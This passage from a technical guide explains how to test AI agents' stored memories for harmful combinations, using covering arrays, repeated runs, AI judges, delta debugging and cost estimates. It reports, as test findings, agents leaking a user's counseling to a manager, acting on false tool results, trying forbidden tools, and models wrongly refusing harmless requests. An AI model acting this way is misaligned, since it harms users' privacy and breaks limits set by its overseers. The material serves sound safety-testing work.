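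Some memories belong to several kinds. A note that a divorce settlement paid off a debt concerns romance, law and money. The classifier has to put it in one category, and the paper found that separating memories by category can fail in such cases. In a test plan, filing the note only under "legal" would set the finance factor to "absent" even though the agent has a financial memory. The tester should record every kind the memory covers, or leave it out of the array and test it separately.

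### Memories that depend on one another

A covering array includes tests where one memory is present and another is absent. Such a test makes no sense if the first memory can't be understood without the second. Many CIMemories entries depend on others in this way. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* quotes one that begins "She began weekly therapy sessions", and only an earlier memory shows that "she" is the girlfriend of Troy, the user.

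Without the memory about the girlfriend, the model can't determine who is in therapy. If the same test includes a memory about Troy's sister, the model may attribute the therapy to her and mention it in a message. The tester would then record a harmful combination of two memories, although the mistake came from removing a third.

There are several ways to prevent this:

- A constraint can require the memory about the girlfriend whenever the therapy note is present.
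- The tester can combine the two memories into one factor with three values: neither, the girlfriend only, or both.
- The tester can rewrite the note as "Troy's girlfriend began weekly therapy sessions". This makes the memories independent, but the agent never wrote that text, so the test no longer checks the store as it is.

Such a constraint may hold for the store but not for the retrieved context. An agent that searches for single entries could retrieve the therapy note without the memory that explains it. If that happens in use, the tests should include that combination. The tester can check the contexts that the agent retrieves for ordinary requests, and should apply the constraint only if the two memories always appear together.

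The tester should forbid a combination of contradictory memories only if the system reliably removes one of them. A memory system that never deletes anything, for example, will contain two home addresses after the user moves.

### Order and timing

*Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes a separate structure, the sequence covering array, for failures that depend on the order of events. Each test is an ordering of events, and every possible order of any *t* events occurs in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. *A group-based structure for perfect sequence covering arrays* (2022) gives the example of medicines that cause a bad reaction only when a patient takes them in a certain order.

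Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, however many events there are, if the second test reverses the order of the first. Covering every order of any *t* events takes at least *t*! tests, as *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) explains, because *t* events have *t*! possible orders and each test contains only one of them.

For an agent, the events might be:

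- A: The user allows the agent to email clients without asking.
- B: The user says that one client wants no more emails.
- C: The agent summarizes its notes.
- D: The developer replaces the model that writes the notes.

The last event is on the list because it can change what an agent remembers. When Zhu and colleagues replaced this model partway through a history, one design that keeps rewriting its notes lost up to 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the replacement. The replacement had little effect on designs that search a store of separate entries.

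Four events have 24 possible orders. The six in this table contain every order of any three. They are the orders that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for answer options, read backward:

| Test | Order of events |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | A, C, D, B |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | D, B, A, C |
| 6 | D, C, A, B |

After each sequence, the tester asks the agent to email all clients. Suppose the agent wrongly includes a client only if the user first mentioned that client (B), then gave the general permission (A), and the agent summarized both notes afterward (C). Test 5 contains this order and reveals the failure. The two tests that cover all pairs, ABCD and DCBA, would miss it.

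The number of tests grows slowly with the number of events. By the same argument as for random tables, 37 orderings are enough to cover every order of any three events out of ten, and 76 are enough for a hundred events.

Some orders are impossible. If B withdrew the permission in A, B could not come before A. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* allows for such constraints, and the array then has to cover only the orders that can occur. DCBA, the reverse of ABCD, would no longer be valid, but DCAB could replace it, and two tests would still cover every possible order of two events.

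The order in which memories appear in the context may also matter, since language models can change their answers when the same options are reordered. *Sequence Covering and Packing Arrays* (Javed, 2024) studies sequences that contain only some of the events, which fits a context that holds only some of the memories. A hundred memories form 9,900 ordered pairs, and a test with room for ten memories covers 45 of them, so covering every pair in both orders takes at least 220 tests. Running each of the 130 tests from the grid twice, the second time with its memories in reverse order, takes 260.

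Testing different orders of events is not always worth the effort. Shuffling the Enron emails made little difference to most of the memory designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested, but had a large effect on one. Sequence covering arrays leave out how much time passes between events. A tester who suspects that a permission becomes risky with age can add a factor for the number of sessions since the user gave it, with values such as 1, 10 and 50.

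### Summaries that change the factors

The memories in the store may differ from the ones the tester intended. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) checked how well a memory system saved the claims in its source material. The system missed 58% of the claims at the easiest level and 88% at the hardest, while the average number of stored facts rose from 9.1 to 20.7 because it often created a new fact instead of updating an old one. A tester who planned ten yes/no factors could find twenty overlapping fragments in the store, with several of the planned facts missing.

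How much this matters depends on the memory's design. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues with GPT-6 Luna, a memory that the model repeatedly summarized had lost 56% of the facts by the last session, and one that it repeatedly consolidated had lost 97%. Systems that searched the original text had lost none. In such systems, the tester can treat stored entries as factors and add or remove them directly.

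If the agent rewrites its notes, it makes more sense to use the original events as factors. In the severance example, these are the two emails. To test the agent without one of them, the tester has to replay the history without it, since deleting it afterward doesn't change the summary. Each row of the array therefore needs its own replay, followed by these steps:

1. Save a copy of the store, so that every probe starts from the same memories.
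2. Check which of the planned facts are still in the store, and whether they are separate, merged or changed.
3. Look for claims that none of the events contained, such as the range of £15,000 to £25,000 for all European staff.
4. Calculate coverage from the facts that reach the retrieved context, including facts inside a merged entry.

The tester can then make a new claim a factor in further tests, placing it directly in the context with other memories to see whether it is dangerous by itself or only in combination. The replays can also reveal summaries that the tester didn't expect. If the agent sees only the £15,000 email, for instance, it might note that all European staff receive £15,000. The tester could never get that note by deleting text from the summary of both emails.

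## Random outputs, imperfect judges and tracing the cause

Covering arrays rely on the idea that each combination needs testing only once, which *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) lists as an important early insight. One test is enough if the program fails every time the combination occurs. But a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so an agent with the booking code and the directory entry may write the indiscreet letter in one run and a discreet one in the next.

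*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of variation in customer service agents. The study fed the agents false information through their tools, such as a message that a flight change had gone through when it hadn't. An agent could discover the error by looking at the booking again. The study ran many of the cases three times. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same agent varied in whether it saw evidence of the error before using the false information, afterward or never.

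### How many runs it takes

Suppose a combination makes the agent fail with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 29 runs for *p* = 0.1 and 299 for *p* = 0.01, or roughly 3/*p*. Testing each of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred memories separately, with 29 runs each, would take 143,550 runs.

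Rows can share this work because each one contains many pairs. A random half-full row contains a given pair setting a quarter of the time, so a run reveals a harmful one with probability *p*/4, or *p*/*v*^*t* in general. Putting this in place of 1/*v*^*t* in the earlier bound for random rows gives

*N* > ln(C(*k*, *t*) · *v*^*t*) / −ln(1 − *p*/*v*^*t*)

For pairs among a hundred yes/no memories, the number of runs rises from 35 to 391 at *p* = 0.1 and to 3,953 at *p* = 0.01. For triples, it rises from 106 to 1,119 and 11,252 at the same values of *p*.

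For ordinary software, the bound proved that a complete table exists. It guarantees less when outputs are random, because even a complete table can produce an unlucky series of safe answers. With rows chosen at random, the bound guarantees that any one harmful setting has less than a 1 in 19,800 chance of never causing a failure. Across all 19,800 settings, the tester would therefore miss fewer than one on average.

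A tester may want a weaker or a stronger promise than this:

| Aim, for pairs among 100 memories | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of exposing one particular harmful setting | 11 | 119 | 1,197 |
| Fewer than one of the 19,800 settings missed on average | 35 | 391 | 3,953 |
| 95% chance of missing none of them | 45 | 510 | 5,150 |

Using new rows is better than repeating the same few. In the ten-row table for a hundred memories, some pairs occur together only in the row with every memory present. The tester would have to run that table 29 times (290 runs) to have the same 95% chance of revealing each pair's failure that 119 random rows provide. New rows also combine each pair with different memories. If another memory in a row hides the failure, repeating that row will never reveal it.

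There is much less sharing when only ten memories fit in the context. The 130 tests from the ten-by-ten grid put each pair together exactly once, so the tester has to repeat every test, which takes a total of 3,770 runs at *p* = 0.1 and 38,870 at *p* = 0.01.

### When the agent also fails without the combination

These numbers assume that the agent never fails for any other reason. If it fails in 2% of runs regardless of its memories, 391 runs will include about eight such failures, and a single failure is no longer evidence against any combination. The tester has to show that the agent fails more often with a given combination than without it.

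Let *p*₀ be the failure rate without the combination and *p*₁ the rate with it. An 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

runs in each condition. If the combination raises the rate from 10% to 20%, that is about 200 runs with it and 200 without. If it raises the rate from 1% to 2%, it is about 2,300 of each.

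This calculation is for one combination chosen in advance. If the tester compares all 4,950 pairs at the 5% level, about 250 harmless pairs will look harmful by chance. The first round of tests can therefore only produce a list of suspect pairs, which the tester has to check with new runs.

### Mistakes by the judge

The judge also makes errors. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. In 10,000 safe runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms. If there are also 20 unsafe answers and the judge catches 18 of them, it flags about 118 answers in total, of which only about 15% are unsafe. This share shrinks as failures become rarer, even if the judge stays equally accurate.

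Missed failures simply increase the number of runs needed. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, a combination that fails with probability 0.1 appears to fail with probability 0.08, and the number of runs rises from 391 to 490.

A false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. He and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels for 120 runs with false information and 40 normal runs. The question was whether the agent had relied on the false information. This is a test of reliability, not of safety, but the judge's task is similar because it has to decide whether a particular piece of information led the agent astray. The judges sometimes gave no verdict, so the totals differ:

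| Judge | False alarms in normal runs | False alarms when the agent had not relied on the false information |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3 of 39 | 15 of 22 |
| Language model told what the false information was | 5 of 32 | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, a diagnosis tool, adapted to the task | 8 of 39 | 16 of 30 |

The judges were much worse when the record contained something suspicious that the agent had handled correctly. The same could happen with memories. A judge given a note about counseling may wrongly flag a letter that only asks for a morning off. Such false alarms would be more common in rows with sensitive memories and would look like failures caused by those memories. Comparing the results with runs without memories wouldn't remove the false alarms.

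The samples are also small. Three false alarms in 39 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 20%, or 300 to 2,000 false alarms in 10,000 safe runs. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 safe answers with no false alarms, and those answers should come from rows with sensitive memories.

Telling the language model judge what to look for raised the share of real cases it found from 56% to 83%. AgentRx found about nine in ten cases when the record contained evidence against the false information, but only 9% when it didn't. A judge of memory failures should therefore be given the retrieved memories as well as the answer, since without them it may be unable to detect that a detail came from another person's file.

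Sometimes a tester can do without a judge. In the credential experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a program searched for unique strings. A program can also search for account numbers or invented names. String search works less well for the letter to the manager, because the agent can reveal the counseling in many different words.

### Confirming a failure

A person or a second judge should read the flagged answer itself to check whether it is really unsafe. The tester should also run the agent again with the same memories to find out how often it gives such answers. Disclosing the counseling once is a real failure, even if the agent doesn't do it again in the next ten runs.

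Not seeing a failure again in a few reruns is a poor reason to dismiss it. If a failure has probability *p* = 0.1 of occurring in each run, the chance that it recurs at least once in three more runs is only 27%. Programmers have the same problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same version of a program. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites an analysis of nine months of failures in Google's Chromium project, which found that ignoring all failures of flaky tests would have missed 76% of the real faults.

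Reruns don't reliably expose false alarms either. In another study the paper cites, automatic reruns confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky, and the paper notes that a flaky test may keep failing. A judge that flags a normal office procedure will probably flag it again in the next run.

When estimating a row's failure rate, the tester should leave out the initial failure that prompted the reruns. If harmless rows fail 1% of the time, about four in 400 will fail on their first run. If the tester then runs each of those four nine more times and sees no failures, the estimated rate for each row is 10% with the first run included and zero without it.

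The no-memory baseline needs repeated runs too. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of runs with or without memories. If the tester runs each probe once with memories and once without, 9% of the probes will fail only with memories, even though memory has no effect. Running both conditions 30 times makes such coincidences easy to recognize.

A second baseline helps account for the judge's mistakes. The tester replaces only the suspected memories with others that are just as sensitive but shouldn't cause the failure. In the counseling example, the directory entry could explain a different booking code. If the judge flags answers given with the replacement memories as often as the original answers, the suspected combination is probably not the cause.

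### Removing memories in halves

A confirmed failure may come from a context with many memories, most of them unrelated to it. Delta debugging (Zeller and Hildebrandt) removes parts of a failing input and keeps each removal that leaves the failure in place. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that starts by removing halves and moves to smaller parts when removing either half stops the failure.

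Suppose a context has eight memories, A to H, and the failure needs C and F. The method would go through these tests, leaving out two that repeat earlier ones:

| Removed | Left in the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | safe |
| E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | safe |
| A, B | C, D, E, F, G, H | unsafe, so continue with these |
| E, F | C, D, G, H | safe |
| G, H | C, D, E, F | unsafe, so continue with these |
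| C, D | E, F | safe |
| E, F | C, D | safe |
| C | D, E, F | safe |
| D | C, E, F | unsafe, so continue with these |
| E | C, F | unsafe, so continue with these |
| C | F | safe |
| F | C | safe |

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any one of the remaining memories stops the failure. For such a small context, the method saves no tests, since removing each memory once would have taken eight. It helps more with large contexts. If one memory out of 64 causes the failure, halving takes at most 12 tests instead of 64.

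Zhou and colleagues applied the method to language models that refuse harmless requests. When a model refused to explain how to "kill a python process", the method traced the refusal to the word "kill", and the model answered after they replaced it with "terminate". Across two collections of harmless requests, rewriting only the parts the method found reduced wrongful refusals by 69% on average. So the method can find causes in a model's input, though the remaining refusals suggest that it doesn't always find all of them.

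To make the results more consistent, Zhou and colleagues turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers. A tester who wants to know how an agent behaves in normal use can't do that. In the example, four of the tests should produce unsafe answers. If the combination causes a failure 80% of the time, the chance that all four answers are unsafe is 41%. If an answer is safe by chance, the method keeps memories that it could have dropped. An unrelated failure or a false alarm is worse, because the method may drop a memory that the failure depends on and continue searching among the wrong ones.

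Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to an elevator controller, a small rover and a robot arm controlled by an AI model, all of which have random behavior. Their basic version runs each reduced input 30 times and accepts it if the same type of failure still occurs about as often. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the reduced input has to fail in about 12. An input that causes the failure just as often as the original would fall short of that about one time in ten by chance.

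Running each of the 12 tests in the example 30 times would take 360 runs. A faster version of the method tries each reduced input once. If the input fails in the same way, the method continues reducing it and checks the result with repeated runs later. If those runs don't confirm the failure, the method goes back to an earlier input. Valle and colleagues don't claim that the results are 1-minimal, because chance can affect which reductions the method accepts, but they found that the reduced inputs often failed more reliably than the originals. If the same is true of agents, the last steps of a search would need fewer runs than the first.

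Delta debugging finds only one cause per run. If C and F can each cause the failure alone, it returns just one of them. The tester can then remove that memory and, if the agent still fails, run the method again. The method also lists only memories that must be present. It would return the booking code and the directory entry, but it would not show that the failure also requires the absence of a note asking for discretion. To discover that, the tester has to add memories to the harmful pair and see which ones prevent the failure.

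Masking can also mislead the search. Suppose the context contains such a note, and the agent fails for an unrelated reason, such as promising the wrong severance payment. If the method removes the note and one of the severance emails together, the agent no longer makes the promise but may write the indiscreet letter instead. If the judge reported only "unsafe", the email would seem unnecessary for the original failure. This is why Valle and colleagues check the type of failure, and a judge of agent memory should also record what went wrong.

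### Removing memories one and two at a time

With ten memories in the context, the tester can remove each one separately and each pair, which takes 10 + 45 = 55 tests, or 1,650 runs at 30 runs per test. That is more than delta debugging usually needs, but the runs can all happen in parallel, while delta debugging has to wait for each test's result before choosing the next.

Removing memories in pairs can reveal causes that single removals miss, for example when either C or F is enough to cause the failure. It also helps when there are two harmful pairs, A with B and C with D. Any single removal leaves one pair intact, so the failure continues. Removing one memory from each pair stops it, and there are four ways to do this.

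These 55 tests, like the pairwise removal measure, reveal nothing if any one of three memories is enough on its own. Delta debugging would find one of the three, and repeating it would find the others.

In all of these tests, the tester should remove memories from the retrieved context. If the tester deletes them from the store instead, the agent may retrieve other memories in their place, and a change in the result could be due to the replacements.

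### Tables that identify the combination

Removing memories to find the cause of a failure takes extra tests. With a larger table, the first round of results is sometimes enough to identify the cause. *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Colbourn and McClary, 2009) describes two kinds of table for this purpose.

In a locating array, no two combinations occur in exactly the same rows, so each would produce a different pattern of failures.

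The four tests from the counseling example show why an ordinary covering array isn't enough. If only the test with the booking code and the directory entry but not the date fails, three pairs of settings could be responsible: code and directory entry both present, code present and date absent, or directory entry present and date absent. Six tests can tell them apart:

| Test | A: date | B: booking code | C: directory entry |
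|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the code and the directory entry together cause the failure, only test 3 fails. If the cause is the code without the date, tests 2 and 3 fail. If it is the directory entry without the date, tests 1 and 3 fail. Each of the other nine pairs of settings also produces its own pattern of failed tests.

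A detecting array makes it easier to work out the cause from the results, because every harmless combination occurs in at least one test that doesn't contain the harmful one, and that test passes. The tester crosses out every combination that occurs in a passing test. Whatever is left is the cause, because the faulty combinations "appear only within failed tests" (*Disjoint spread systems and fault location*, 2021).

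The six tests above are not a detecting array. If the code without the date is the cause, tests 2 and 3 fail, and the tester can't rule out "code and directory entry both present" because it occurs only in test 3. A detecting array for three memories needs all eight possible tests, compared with six for a locating array and four for a covering array.

Locating arrays for pairs stay fairly small as the number of factors grows. Konishi, Kojima and colleagues (2019) report in *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* that ten yes/no factors need 11 rows, while an ordinary covering array needs six. For a system with 189 yes/no factors and ten factors with three values, their program found a locating array with 39 rows. At strength three, it succeeded for only 11 of 35 test systems, mainly because it ran out of computer memory.

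The arrays that Konishi and colleagues build work only if there is at most one harmful combination and it has exactly the planned strength. Suppose the code and the directory entry together cause a failure in test 3, and a separate problem causes one in test 2 because the agent has neither the date nor the directory entry. The same tests would fail if the cause were the code without the date, so the tester blames the wrong pair. Colbourn and McClary also define arrays for several causes, but these need more rows, and Kampel notes a lack of effective tools for building such arrays.

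The same thing can happen if the agent gives a safe answer by chance. If the code without the date is the real cause but test 2 happens to pass, only test 3 fails, which is the result the tester would expect if the code and the directory entry were the cause. With a detecting array, one lucky run could lead the tester to rule out the real cause. Running each test many times reduces this risk, but it doesn't help with masking. If another memory prevents the failure in test 2, the test will pass every time.

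### Learning from the failed runs

Safe answers are weak evidence when a harmful combination causes failures only occasionally, so it can be better to start from the failures. Suppose one pair of memories causes a failure with probability 0.1 when both are present, and nothing else causes failures. The 391 random half-full rows will produce about ten failures, and both memories will be present in all of them. Any other memory has only a 1 in 512 chance of having the same value in all ten, so there is an 83% chance that none of the other 98 does and the failures alone identify the pair.

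False alarms make the harmful pair harder to identify. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs, it will add about four false alarms to the ten real failures. The harmful pair then appears in at least ten of the 14 flagged runs, but so do about seven other pairs on average, most of which include one of the two responsible memories. The tester can check these candidates with new runs that each contain only one of the pairs. If two different pairs cause failures, neither has to appear in every failed run, so the tester should look for pairs that are unusually common among the failed runs. The methods for finding strong interactions in prompts do this more systematically and can handle larger combinations.

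With the 130-test grid, a failed test leaves at most 45 pairs to investigate, and removing memories from that context can narrow them down.

### Testing the explanation in new situations

Even when a pair of memories reliably causes a failure, the failure may also depend on something that was the same in every test, such as the wording of the request. *ProbeAgent* (2026) addresses this problem for agent failures in general by creating new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, then checking whether the same agent makes the same mistake. The paper reports 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations. In the counseling example, a tester could ask for a message to a colleague instead of the manager and use a different clinic and booking code. If the agent still reveals the counseling, the failure isn't specific to the original letter.

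The responsible memories may also result from an earlier mistake. *MemTrace* (2026) gives the example of a user preference that the agent stores correctly but later overwrites with an incorrect update. Its method starts from a failure, finds the relevant messages and follows the information through the memory system to the faulty step. Deleting the incorrect preference would stop this failure, but the agent could make the same kind of mistake the next time it updates its memory.

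## What a test plan for agent memories would cost

An office assistant's memories might fall into ten kinds: health, family, pay, clients, appointments, account details, permissions, past workflows, reference codes and public records. Each kind can have one of the four values described earlier (absent, current, outdated or belonging to someone else), which makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Each combination has at most ten memories, few enough to fit in the agent's context, so the tester can place them there directly.

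### Rows, probes and repeats

Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list the smallest arrays known at the time for up to ten factors, and the fewest rows that any such array could have. For ten factors with four values, their figures compare with the simple bounds like this:

| Strength | Settings to cover | Lower bound *v*^*t* | Better lower bound | Best published array | Random-row bound |
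|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 102 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 76 | 112 | 569 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 304 | 508 | 2,783 |

Later searches may have found smaller arrays, but for pairs they can be at most five rows shorter. NIST also offers ready-made arrays for download, which come from a version of IPOG and may be larger than the best known.

The tester runs every row with every probe. With 40 probes, the number Al-Tawaha and colleagues used, the 24 rows for pairs make 960 different tests. If a harmful combination causes a failure in one run out of ten, each test needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once, or 27,840 runs in total.

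The no-memory baseline adds only 40 × 29 = 1,160 runs. Without memories, all 24 rows are the same test, so each probe needs one baseline and not one per row. Pairing every run with its own baseline would nearly double the cost. The total is

runs = (rows + 1) × probes × repeats = 25 × 40 × 29 = 29,000

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. If the agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in each run, that costs 12 cents. A judge using the same model might read 2,500 tokens and write 250, adding 3 cents. At 15 cents per run, the plan would cost $4,350. Testing all 1,048,576 combinations with the same number of runs for each would cost about $182 million.

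The number of tokens is the least certain part of this estimate. If the agent's tasks used a hundred times as many, the plan would cost about $350,000. Caching would lower the cost, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input it has stored from an earlier request, such as the agent's standing instructions. If 6,000 of the 10,000 input tokens are the same in every run, the cost falls to about $3,000. Anthropic also charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, according to a price list for its earlier 5.1 models. This discount suits the judge better than the agent, which has to see the result of one step before taking the next.

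### Shuffling the array between repeats

The tester could cover many more combinations of three and four memories by running 29 randomly relabeled versions of the 24 rows instead of the same rows 29 times. Colbourn and colleagues note that renaming the values within a column gives another covering array of the same size. For example, the tester could swap "current" and "outdated" throughout the health column and make similar random changes in the others. The 29 versions take the same number of runs as 29 repeats and still contain every pair setting at least 29 times.

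The table shows the chance of exposing a failure with one particular request, if the combination causes it in a tenth of runs:

| Values that the failure needs | Same 24 rows, 29 times | 29 shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 95% | about 99% |
| 3 | at most 36% | about 66% |
| 4 | at most 9% | about 24% |

With this many runs, though, random rows would do about as well as shuffled arrays. The covering array has a clearer advantage in the first 24 tests, which include all 720 pair settings, while 24 random rows would miss about 150. So the array is most useful for quickly finding failures that happen nearly every time.

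Shuffling is less attractive if the agent rewrites its notes and the tester has to replay a history for every row. Suppose a history has 200 messages and processing each one costs 2.4 cents. One replay then costs $4.80 and can be used for all 40 probes. Replaying 24 histories costs $115, but 29 shuffled versions need 696 histories, which cost about $3,340 to replay.

### Which choice costs the most

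Each row of this table changes one thing in the plan for pairs. The array sizes for more than two values come from Colbourn and colleagues.

| Change | Rows | Repeats | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 29 | 29,000 | $4,350 |
| Two values per kind | 6 | 29 | 8,120 | $1,218 |
| Five values per kind | 36 | 29 | 42,920 | $6,438 |
| Twelve kinds of memory | 24 | 29 | 29,000 | $4,350 |
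| 80 probes | 24 | 29 | 58,000 | $8,700 |
| All triples | 112 | 29 | 131,080 | $19,662 |
| Failures in 1% of runs | 24 | 299 | 299,000 | $44,850 |
| All combinations of four | 508 | 29 | 590,440 | $88,566 |

Strength and the rarity of failures affect the cost most. Each step up in strength multiplies the cost by about 4.5, and looking for failures that are ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. The two effects multiply together, so covering all triples to find failures that occur in 1% of runs would cost about $203,000.

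Adding a fifth value increases the number of rows by about half when testing pairs, but at strength four it raises the number from 508 to 1,245. Adding two more kinds of memory requires no extra rows for pairs, because Colbourn and colleagues found a 24-row array for twelve factors. A tester who is unsure whether to treat reference codes as a separate factor should therefore do so.

The table doesn't include the time people spend reading flagged answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a judge that agreed with people about 91% of the time, but even a judge with that rate of agreement can produce hundreds of false alarms in a plan of this size.

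### A plan in stages

The tester can start with the cheapest tests and spend more only where the stakes or the results justify it.

1. **One version of the array.** Run all 24 rows and the baseline once with each probe. This takes 1,000 runs and finds most failures that happen nearly every time. If there are many, the developer should fix them before anyone pays for more tests.
2. **The other 28 versions.** These look for failures that happen only sometimes.
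3. **Nearly empty contexts.** The rows contain seven or eight memories on average, so a note that prevents a failure will often be present. The tester can add ten rows with only four memories each, choosing new memories for every repeat. A particular pair then appears about four times with each request, which gives roughly a one in three chance of exposing a failure that occurs in a tenth of runs.
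4. **Triples of high-stakes memories.** Here these might be health, pay, account details and permissions. Number the values from 0 to 3, choose the first three freely and set the fourth to the remainder of their sum after division by 4. Any three values determine the fourth, so 64 rows cover all triples. The other six kinds can vary at random. The tester runs these rows only with the ten probes where a mistake would do the most harm.
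5. **Confirmation.** For each suspected cause, remove memories one and two at a time, which takes 1,650 runs for a context of ten. Confirmed failures should then get a few more runs with the memories in the store and retrieval switched on.

If the tests produce 20 suspected causes, the stages cost:

| Stage | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the array | 1,000 | $150 |
| The other 28 versions | 28,000 | $4,200 |
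| Nearly empty contexts | 11,600 | $1,740 |
| Triples of high-stakes memories | 18,560 | $2,784 |
| Confirming 20 causes | 33,000 | $4,950 |
| Total | 92,160 | $13,824 |

This is less than the cost of covering triples of all ten kinds with all 40 probes, even before confirming any failures.

Reading the flagged answers could cost more than the runs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers in the first four stages, a person must read about 590 false alarms. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, that costs about $2,500. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, close to one judge's rate in normal customer service runs, it would cost nearly $20,000. Improving the judge may therefore save more money than finding a smaller array.

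### Other ways to spend 29,000 runs

Instead of using an array, a tester could sample the memory stores of real users, as the snapshots by Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest. The same budget covers the baseline and 696 stores, each tried once with all 40 probes. The sample would contain summaries, contradictions and odd details that no tester would have listed. It can also show how often failures happen in ordinary use, which an array can't.

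Testing the 696 stores can miss failures caused by rare combinations of memories. Suppose one user in a hundred has a pair of memories that causes a failure in a tenth of runs. For a given request, testing the 696 stores has about a 50% chance of revealing the failure. The shuffled arrays have about a 99% chance if the tester has listed both memories, but otherwise they may never include the pair.

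Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that could reduce the number of agent runs needed to test many stores, because a tester could run the agent only on contexts that the monitor flags. Before the model answers, the monitor checks the request and the retrieved memories, for example for whether they concern different people, and predicts whether a violation will follow. It caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical practice data and 98.4% in the registrar data, but its other scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings, respectively, were correct. It was also trained on the judge's labels, many of which were wrong, and a check for mismatched people would probably miss the booking code and directory entry, since both concern the same user.

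### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, U-Fuzz. It starts from a saved memory store and a question with a known answer, then changes one of the two. It might reword the question, ask about something that isn't in memory, update a fact or delete one. It keeps the changes that make the agent retrieve new memories or new groups of memories, and builds further tests from those changes.

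The table gives the average number of different failures found in 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations:

| Memory system | Random changes | Search for unread memories | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

The second method tries only to reach memories that the agent hasn't yet retrieved. On Graphiti, it reached 47% of the stored memories and U-Fuzz reached 46%, yet U-Fuzz found twice as many failures. Apparently, reaching a memory once is weak evidence that the agent will use it correctly with a different question. Covering arrays may have the same weakness, since they count a pair as covered after a single test.

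U-Fuzz finds errors that the office plan would miss, such as an agent that still retrieves a deleted fact. It also works when the tester can't see what the agent retrieves. But it checks whether answers are correct, so it would miss the letter that accurately tells the manager the user is going to counseling. A tester would need to add a safety judge to catch that letter.

The search also doesn't guarantee coverage of combinations. U-Fuzz tries to apply each type of change to each suitable target at least once, which is closer to testing single factors than pairs. Changes can accumulate over several rounds, but two particular memories may never be tested together. If the search finds no failures, the tester can't list the combinations it has ruled out. The two methods would work well together, with rows of the array as starting points for the search.

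### Testing the agent's tools and workflow

Other methods vary the agent's actions rather than its memories. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, which uses a language model to list the sequences of tool calls an agent might make and how each could go wrong. For example, the agent might pick the wrong search result, act on an old account number or skip a final check. SafeAudit turns these patterns into 500 test cases for each environment, such as email or banking.

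To see what existing safety tests miss, Chen and colleagues turned the failures in those tests into rules and added the rules to the agent's instructions. They report that more than 20% of SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe. The share ranged from 5.6% to 78% across environments for three small models, and from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5. Because the cases were designed to cause trouble, these figures aren't estimates of how often agents fail in use. The share rose as they used more cases and then leveled off. They don't claim to cover every unsafe pattern.

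One of SafeAudit's cases resembles a memory failure. The agent has to handle an invoice in one email thread but takes the payment link from another. An array of memories would miss this because both threads are part of the task. But SafeAudit doesn't vary what the agent remembers, so it would not find the letter to the manager.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, use the program's own description of its agents to draw a graph of the agents, the tools each one may or may not use, and which agents can hand over work to others. Each agent and each connection in the graph needs at least one test, which produced 403 requirements across ten workflows. In 23 of 248 tests of forbidden tools, a tempting request led an agent to try the tool anyway.

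This method needs no judge to detect a forbidden call, because the program records every call the agent attempts. Testing each of the 403 requirements five times takes only 2,015 runs. But an agent that uses a forbidden tool in a tenth of runs will, by chance, avoid it in all five runs 59% of the time. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once and state that full coverage doesn't guarantee safety. The indiscreet letter would also pass this test, because the assistant is allowed to send email.

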